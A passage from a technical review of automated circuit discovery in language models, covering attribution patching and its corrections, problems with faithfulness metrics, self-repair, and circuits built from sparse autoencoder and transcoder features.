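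Conmy and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and measured how well ACDC separated the edges in the hand-found circuits from the others. Their score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. ACDC scored 0.869 on names, 0.853 on greater-than and 0.982 on a third task, in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. The first two scores fell to 0.589 and 0.461 when ACDC used the logit or probability difference as its metric instead of the KL divergence.

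The circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for testing automatic methods. Wang and colleagues had mostly described classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues turned Wang's circuit into a list of edges by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. With the MLP layers included, the list had 1,041 edges, some of which the model may not use.

### Estimating every patch at once

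Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), replaced the separate runs with one approximation. If L is the metric and a is some activation, then for a small change

L(a_corrupted) − L(a_clean) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how fast L changes as a changes. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, gives this gradient for every activation at once. Estimating every patch therefore requires two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than actually patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

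The formula above describes noising, which puts corrupted activations into the clean run. Nanda did the reverse, putting clean activations into the corrupted run and using the corrupted run's gradient. The approximation was fairly good for small pieces, such as one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Nanda proposed it as a way to find candidates for real patching, so missing an important component would be worse than including a useless one.

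Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. The input of a component v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so L has the same gradient with respect to each term in the sum. One backward pass therefore covers all the edges:

score(u → v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, while ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. (Syed and colleagues describe ACDC's cost as exponential in the number of components. But it tests each edge at most once, so the number of runs grows only with the square.)

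EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the same three tasks, although its scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Rough scores can still rank most of the right edges near the top. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better on the Python task than EAP alone, which fits Nanda's suggestion to use the estimate as a first pass.

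### When the gradient is flat

The approximation can fail completely if an activation is saturated, meaning that a small change to it has no effect. Suppose the metric depends on an activation a through

f(a) = min(a, 1)

with a = 3 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers f from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. But f is flat at 3, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. The method gives no credit to an activation that determines the whole result. In Nanda's direction the gradient comes from the corrupted run, where it is 1, and the estimate is (3 − 0) × 1 = 3. This time the true change is +1, so the estimate is three times too large.

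Averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values solves the problem. Between 0 and 1 the gradient is 1, and between 1 and 3 it is 0, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exactly right. This technique, called integrated gradients, came from research on which input words matter to a prediction. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP:

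score(u → v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · average over k = 1, …, m of ∂L/∂(input of v) on blend k

Blend k of m is a run whose token embeddings lie k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They used five blends, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. In the example, five blends would put a at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only the first has a gradient of 1. The estimate would be −3 × 1/5 = −0.6, which is too small but no longer zero. In a real model the blending happens at the embeddings, and an activation in a later layer may not move in a straight line between its two values, so even very many blends wouldn't make the estimate exact.

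EAP-IG also lets researchers use the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions as the metric. On a clean run this divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient and therefore every EAP score would be zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where they generally aren't zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of the methods' circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They ran each circuit with all edges outside it corrupted and scaled the result so that 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones, though researchers disagree about how to score faithfulness. The biggest improvements came on tasks where EAP did badly. In one task, the model should choose a plural verb after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they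 had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no inputs in the circuit. When the researchers removed the disconnected parts from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges, no edges were left.

On the capitals task, with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. But on the name-choosing task, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. On every task, EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the real effects than EAP's did, but they weren't consistently closer in size. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the most important edges, roughly the top 50, more accurately.

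Researchers still use EAP-IG in 2026. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which edits a model's knowledge by changing circuits, uses it specifically to avoid saturation.

### Errors from adding up positions

ACDC and EAP evaluate each edge once for the whole prompt, although a head may matter at one word and not at the next. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identified two errors this causes. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and looks irrelevant. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

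They measured both errors on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small by ranking edges with and without each error. Removing the cancellation error changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts. Removing the second error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

Their version of EAP scores each edge separately at each position, and also scores edges that cross positions through attention. For these cross-position edges, it replaces one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recomputes that head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient. The softmax inside the head therefore adds no approximation error, but everything after the head still does.

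Position 7 may hold a verb in one prompt and a name in another, so Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each stretch. "War" and "Black Plague" then count as the same position. Circuits based on labels that a language model wrote and applied were about as faithful as those based on human labels. On the greater-than task, where every prompt has the same structure, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones but were equally faithful.

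### Changing or correcting the gradient

Some recent methods change the backward pass itself. Relevance patching (RelP, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a prediction's score back through a network layer by layer. EAP-GP, also from 2025, is another attempt to deal with saturation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, credit both with more faithful circuits, but they asked a different question: when is the ordinary estimate wrong, and by how much? Their answer starts from the next term in the approximation:

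true change ≈ δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, ∇L is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For L = a², with a going from 3 to 0, the gradient term is −3 × 6 = −18, twice the true change of −9. The second term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, so the sum is exactly −9. One extra backward pass can compute the second term for a component without building H.

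Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output was 2 to 66 times as large and barely correlated with it (0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore arises in the layers after the patch.

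The second term alone can't rescue the saturation example, because at a = 3 the function is flat and has no curvature either. It can also overshoot when δ is large. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides δ into several steps and corrects each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
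|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The integrated gradients in this table follow each head's own activation from one value to the other, which is slower but more exact than EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang estimated that this method would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, but by their own count it needs ten backward passes per head, the same as the five-step correction. With ten passes each, the two methods tied on seven of the nine smaller tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. The corrections helped less on factual recall, where the error stayed above 30% in every model.

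Correcting attribution patching's errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the name-choosing circuit, ranks seventh by real patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. One correction moved it up to twelfth.

Zhang and Wang suggest checking each component first and correcting only those whose second term is large relative to the first. On GPT-2 small, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the check uses the same second term as the single correction, so it can save work only when the correction takes several steps. They also describe a later method, Guided-AP, which actually patches a few components, learns the typical errors in the estimates, and adjusts the remaining estimates to match.

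### Learning to search

Both ACDC and EAP need a new search for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single search procedure for many behaviours using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The learned policy then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or all of a component's outgoing edges, and determines when to stop. It receives a reward for each edge it removes, but a much larger penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of the name, greater-than and Python tasks, then tested it on seven new behaviours.

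The table gives the size of the circuit each method needed for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, measured here by KL divergence, and the number of forward passes in the search:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 211 edges, 11,918 passes | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 passes |
| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 passes | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 passes |
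| Gendered pronoun | 67 edges, 4,155 passes | 100 edges | 390 edges, 2,422 passes |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 passes | not reached with 3,000 | 290 edges, 2,446 passes |

EAP-IG has no pass count because, once it has scored the edges, it selects them without further runs. ACDC found the smallest circuits for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, but on capitals it never scored above 0.72 at any threshold Khadka tried. EAP-IG needs by far the least compute and works well when a few edges account for most of the behaviour.

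The policy's low pass counts do not include its training, which took about 600,000 passes. The pronoun and syllogism results also needed about 40,000 more passes each to adapt the policy to the new behaviour. Without this adaptation, its syllogism circuit had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can carry over to new behaviours, not that it saves computation. The policy learned something beyond EAP-IG's ranking. On nine of the ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits built from the same number of top-scoring edges, and the ranking would have dropped 30% to 50% of the edges the policy kept.

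### Ranking without corrupted prompts

All of these searches need corrupted prompts, and a different choice of corruption can give a different circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to rank components using paraphrases instead. They wrote five paraphrases for each of 100 examples of a task, computed the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and averaged it over each example's paraphrases, which should cancel some of the effects of wording. In each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size, treating the attention heads and the MLP separately. A head scores highly if its layer's gradients agree across examples and if its own weights make up a large share of those directions.

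Spectral circuit analysis ranks 144 heads and 24 MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small, but doesn't find edges. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the EAP methods by patching the top-ranked heads and measuring how quickly performance changed, so the evaluation still used corrupted prompts. On four of the six tasks they show in detail, it did better than all three versions of EAP within the first ten heads. On the name-choosing task, its top ten heads all belonged to the published circuit, as did EAP-IG's. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less preparation, though it still needs some, because the loss for each task compares right answers with wrong ones.

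### What people still have to work out

ACDC and the EAP methods return a subgraph, and spectral circuit analysis returns a ranked list. Neither result shows what the parts compute. For example, an edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6 doesn't show that 5.5 helps to signal where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues worked that out by studying attention patterns and using prompts that changed the name and its position separately. Conmy and colleagues left that explanation to researchers, and Khadka likewise automates "the search alone". The same searches can run on learned features, which are easier to label than whole heads, but a person or a program still has to label them.

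People also have to choose the prompts, and the explanation of a circuit can depend heavily on that choice. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, still used ordinary activation and path patching to study how models such as Qwen3-8B choose premises and rules in a written chain of reasoning. They designed five kinds of corrupted prompt, which change a fact, the conditions of a rule, the content of a rule, the premise already selected, or the order of steps in the worked examples. For each decision, patching about 3% of the attention heads at the position where the model makes that decision restored most of the original behaviour. The researchers could describe one group of heads as matching rule conditions with known premises because they had written prompts that changed those conditions and kept the rest of the format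 the same.

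## 2023 to 2026: whether a circuit explains the behaviour

Most automatic searches look for a small circuit that stays faithful to the model, so their results are only as trustworthy as the faithfulness score. But in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

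### The same circuit with different scores

To test a circuit, some researchers ablate whole components outside it, while others ablate single edges. They replace the ablated activations with averages, zeros or activations from another prompt. Some circuits also specify where in the sentence each part matters, but not every test takes this into account. Wang and colleagues had reported that the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small accounts for 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied the test in these ways, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0%, meaning that it preferred the wrong name, to above 100%.

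Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially. Ablating components leaves the remaining heads with all their connections to each other, including those outside the circuit, while ablating edges removes those extra connections. The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with ones from three-name prompts instead of averages, and when they ignored token positions. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which kept only the circuit's edges at their specified positions, had a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so some of what the circuit leaves out must normally reduce that preference.

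A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the percentage, which here gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Taking the percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts.

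Scores also varied widely between prompts even with the same method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for choosing names and completing Python documentation behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

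Circuits made of learned features can also have extreme faithfulness scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that faithfulness is meaningless. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that a name comes next, while replacing them with zeros destroys it. Researchers should therefore use zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name, and averages if they are interested only in how it chooses between names.

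Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that software had compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, the transformer computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt, so swapping in another prompt's activation changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary. But setting it to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods against a correct circuit that included this edge, although all three methods used or approximated swaps between prompts. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the correct circuit and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

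Wang and colleagues' other two tests, completeness and minimality, also have problems. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván point out that removing a component can make an incomplete circuit complete, and that a circuit can pass all three tests while containing a smaller one that also passes. Both can happen in a model with three independent heads. Head A adds 2 to the logit difference, B adds 1 and D subtracts 1, for a total of 2. The circuit {A, B} gives 3, so it is incomplete. Removing B leaves {A}, which gives 2, the same as the model. If A is then removed from both the circuit and the model, each gives 0. {A} therefore passes as complete, because the test only removes heads that are in the circuit, so B and D stay in the model and cancel out. Both {A} and the larger circuit {A, B, D} pass all three tests.

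### Self-repair

Faithfulness tests also rely on the rest of the model not compensating for what the experimenter removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect on it. Without compensation, the drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer may also disrupt later ones.

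To find out why, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the later layers changed:

compensation = Σ over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before)

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout can't be the cause here, because the model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the cause in GPT-2.

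Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, which was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

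Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation, because ablating a head tends to shorten the final stream and so enlarge all the other contributions. If the divisor changes from s to s′, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later component behaves differently. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure only a rough indication. Rescaling also depends on the kind of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, setting the head's output to zero always reduced the divisor, while replacing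 it with the head's output on other text reduced the divisor on 91% of them.

Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. In Pythia-160M, where this was tested, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

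Both mechanisms follow from how the model normally works, so neither requires spare parts that act only when another part fails. But Rushing and Nanda suspect that some heads do take over from others, and that a backup head copies the name if the stream contains no sign that an earlier head has done so. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups began copying names.

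They also argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A search only has to decide whether a component matters, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair rarely hides them. Self-repair can still cause borderline components to be misclassified, and it may be nearly complete on a narrow task, as when Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers.

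Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups addresses that case. It scores each head by its growth, which is how much more removing the head matters once the main heads are gone. The method measures the effect of a removal as the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the model's normal probabilities. They also proved that no method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model can always tell a fully dormant backup from a useless head.

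As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, instead of the three Name Movers. The AUC for identifying the known backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.98, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

They then checked whether a circuit with the new heads responds to losing the Name Movers as the full model does. With no backup heads in the circuit, the gap between its response and the model's was 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the published circuit. But a simpler method, which ranked heads only by their effect after the removal, reduced it to 0.18, even though its heads resembled the known backups much less. A better completeness score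 therefore doesn't guarantee that the added heads are the right ones.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On induction tasks in eight other models, the heads selected by the score did better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

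### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A circuit can be faithful because it contains several mechanisms, each of which the model uses on different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing prompts from two tasks. They used EAP-IG to find circuits from 600 prompts of one task, 600 of the other, or 300 of each, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on new prompts from both tasks.

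In the table below, each row is a kind of circuit and each column is a test. The GPT-2 small circuits come from choosing a name (the first task) and continuing a repeated sequence. The Llama-3.1-8B circuits come from addition (the first task) and recalling which object is in which box. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a run with everything corrupted.

| Circuit found on | GPT-2: names | GPT-2: sequences | Llama: addition | Llama: boxes |
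|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Second task only | −0.47 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

GPT-2's sequence circuit scores −0.47 on names, which is worse than having no circuit. The mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks, but its scores alone don't show that it combines two mechanisms. Its edges make this clearer: 39% are shared with only the name circuit, 32% with only the sequence circuit, 27% with both and 2% with neither. The mixed circuit probably has room for both mechanisms because 5% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 1,600.

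Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a combined circuit. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP, mixing failed for two of nine task pairs. In one, Llama's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone.

Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of item, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the last box.

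The pairs that failed in only one direction are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because one circuit may contain the other and because the failures can be small. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure if the score falls short by more than random variation would explain, typically about 6 percentage points. They treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence. Four of these are from the name-choosing task, including one that changes names to labels such as "Person X". This fits the separate circuits that Franco and colleagues traced for different prompts.

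Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges score highly on them, then finding a circuit for each group. On the GPT-2 mixture, this produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one of the two tasks. Within single tasks, the method largely separated the variants in the seven strongest cases, but in only four of those did the circuits clearly work on different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

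"The circuit for a task" is therefore best read as the edges that matter on average over a particular set of prompts. Rai and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

### Stricter tests

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if the researchers are wrong about what its parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests their explanation of the parts. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher states what each part of the circuit computes, then replaces that part's activation with its activation on a random prompt that should give the same result. If a component is supposed to detect whether a number is even, for instance, its activation for 8 should work just as well for 14. Activations outside the circuit are supposed not to matter,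 so the researcher replaces those with activations from other prompts too. If the model's output changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Kissane and colleagues used similar reasoning when they kept only whether the repeated name came before or after "and", and changed everything else. Causal scrubbing applies this reasoning to the whole explanation at once, on a version of the model that separates every path from input to output. This takes a great deal of computation. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the model's twelve layers, even without counting positions. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their own experiments, noting that it is often intractable.

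Wang and colleagues' tests for completeness and minimality also involve searching through many subsets of heads. In 2024 Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests that check similar criteria without such a search, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Unlike a single score, a statistical test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the result.

A simpler check is to compare the circuit with random edges, as Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with an inanimate thing, such as "storm". They subtracted the average logit of over 400 nouns for inanimate things from that of over 400 nouns for people, and used EAP-IG to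 find circuits in four models. To reach 85% faithfulness, the circuit needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models.

Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful. This was an easy test to pass, because the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer was among the most important in these models, and a random tenth of the edges would usually leave it out. In a harder test, removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. Removing other groups of 20 edges did much less damage. Punzo and colleagues also deleted the circuit and searched again, but found no strong backup circuit.

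Khadka ran similar checks on the circuits that the learned search policy found for new behaviours. Random subgraphs of the same size had a faithfulness of zero. For the six behaviours with a published circuit, the policy's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified. This overlap is encouraging, but Khadka's circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, so they could also include many components that don't matter.

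Punzo and colleagues then tested their circuits on new sentences, on new answers (names of particular people and things instead of ordinary nouns), and on both at once. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets:

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
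| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The circuits mostly still worked with one change but not with two, while the full models still did well. Repeating the search with different samples of the original prompts hadn't revealed this, because it gave nearly the same circuits each time. Qwen's circuit, by far the smallest, was the only one to fail on new sentences alone, perhaps because it lacked connections that the original sentences didn't need. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour, but not *the* circuit for the concept. They kept only prompts that the models handled correctly, less than half of the total, so their circuits can't explain the models' mistakes.

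Shared tests make search methods easier to compare by removing some of the differences between studies. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose in 2025, and Rai and colleagues follow its method of scoring faithfulness. A search method's rank still depends on the benchmark's prompts and ablations.

### What to ask of a published circuit

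- What exactly did the researchers ablate, and what did they put in its place? Two scores are comparable only if these choices match.
- How much do the scores vary between prompts? The worst cases and the spread are more informative than the average.
- Which other circuits would score as well? Random edges are the minimum comparison, and the next-highest-ranked edges are a better one.
- Does the circuit work on prompts with different wording or different answers, and does a circuit found on those prompts work on the original ones?
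- If the main components are removed from both the circuit and the full model, does performance change in the same way?
- Did anyone test what each part is supposed to compute? Punzo and colleagues ran many of the other checks, but they call their own account of what the components do preliminary.

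## 2024 to 2026: circuits built from learned features

A component's role in a circuit is hard to explain if the component also does several unrelated jobs. The head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, helped with line widths, years and the pieces of long words. Many single neurons also respond to a mixture of topics with nothing obvious in common. In 2024, researchers therefore began to build circuits from features, which are directions that each stand for one concept.

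The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A stream of 768 numbers can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are present at any one token, the model can represent each concept with its own direction from this larger set, and the small overlaps between directions cause little interference. Concepts are then spread over many neurons, and each neuron responds to many of them.

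Sparse autoencoders, which Kissane and colleagues used on the name-choosing circuit, try to undo this. They rewrite an activation x as

x = Σ over features i of f_i(x) × v_i + b + error

where v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active it is, and b is a constant. The dictionary has many more features than x has numbers. Training reduces the error while penalising activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People label the features afterwards, mostly by reading the passages that activate them most.

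### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M and treated the learned features as nodes of the model. They also treated the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes, so no part of the activations was left out. They scored the nodes with attribution patching, using integrated gradients, and kept those above a threshold. The main task was to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete".

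Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours feature circuits, because each error node is a whole vector that can contain any information not captured by the dictionary. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

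The circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and help move that information there. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the readable part of such circuits depends on a remainder nobody has interpreted.

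Features did prove useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, because it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those related to gender, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

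### Why transcoders make the links linear

A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the link changes with the prompt. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one sentence, but it wouldn't show whether the same happens on another sentence, or whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

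Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder reads the layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output:

activation of feature i: z_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

output = Σ over features i of z_i × d_i + a constant

The encoder vector e_i determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector d_i is what it writes. The training loss is

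‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × Σ over i of z_i

The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero.

Suppose feature s in an early layer is active. It adds z_s × d_s to the residual stream. A feature t in a later layer reads the stream by taking a dot product with e_t, so the contribution of s to t, before t applies its threshold, is

z_s × (d_s · e_t)

All the curved functions are now inside the features, and only additions and dot products lie between them. If d_s · e_t is 0.5 and s has an activation of 3, then s contributes 1.5. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only z_s changes. (Normalisation and attention weights still have to be held fixed.)

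Replacing d_s with token embeddings shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to label features without reading any text that activated them. They correctly guessed that one feature responded to semicolons between academic citations, based on its links to features for surnames, years, an opening bracket and semicolons.

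They then replaced MLP layer 10 in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit with a transcoder. A handful of its features recovered most of the performance. Each was active for a range of start years and promoted the years after that range. Features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 units were used. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted every year about equally, made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

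### Building an attribution graph

A team at Anthropic turned this into a general procedure. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude Haiku 3.5:

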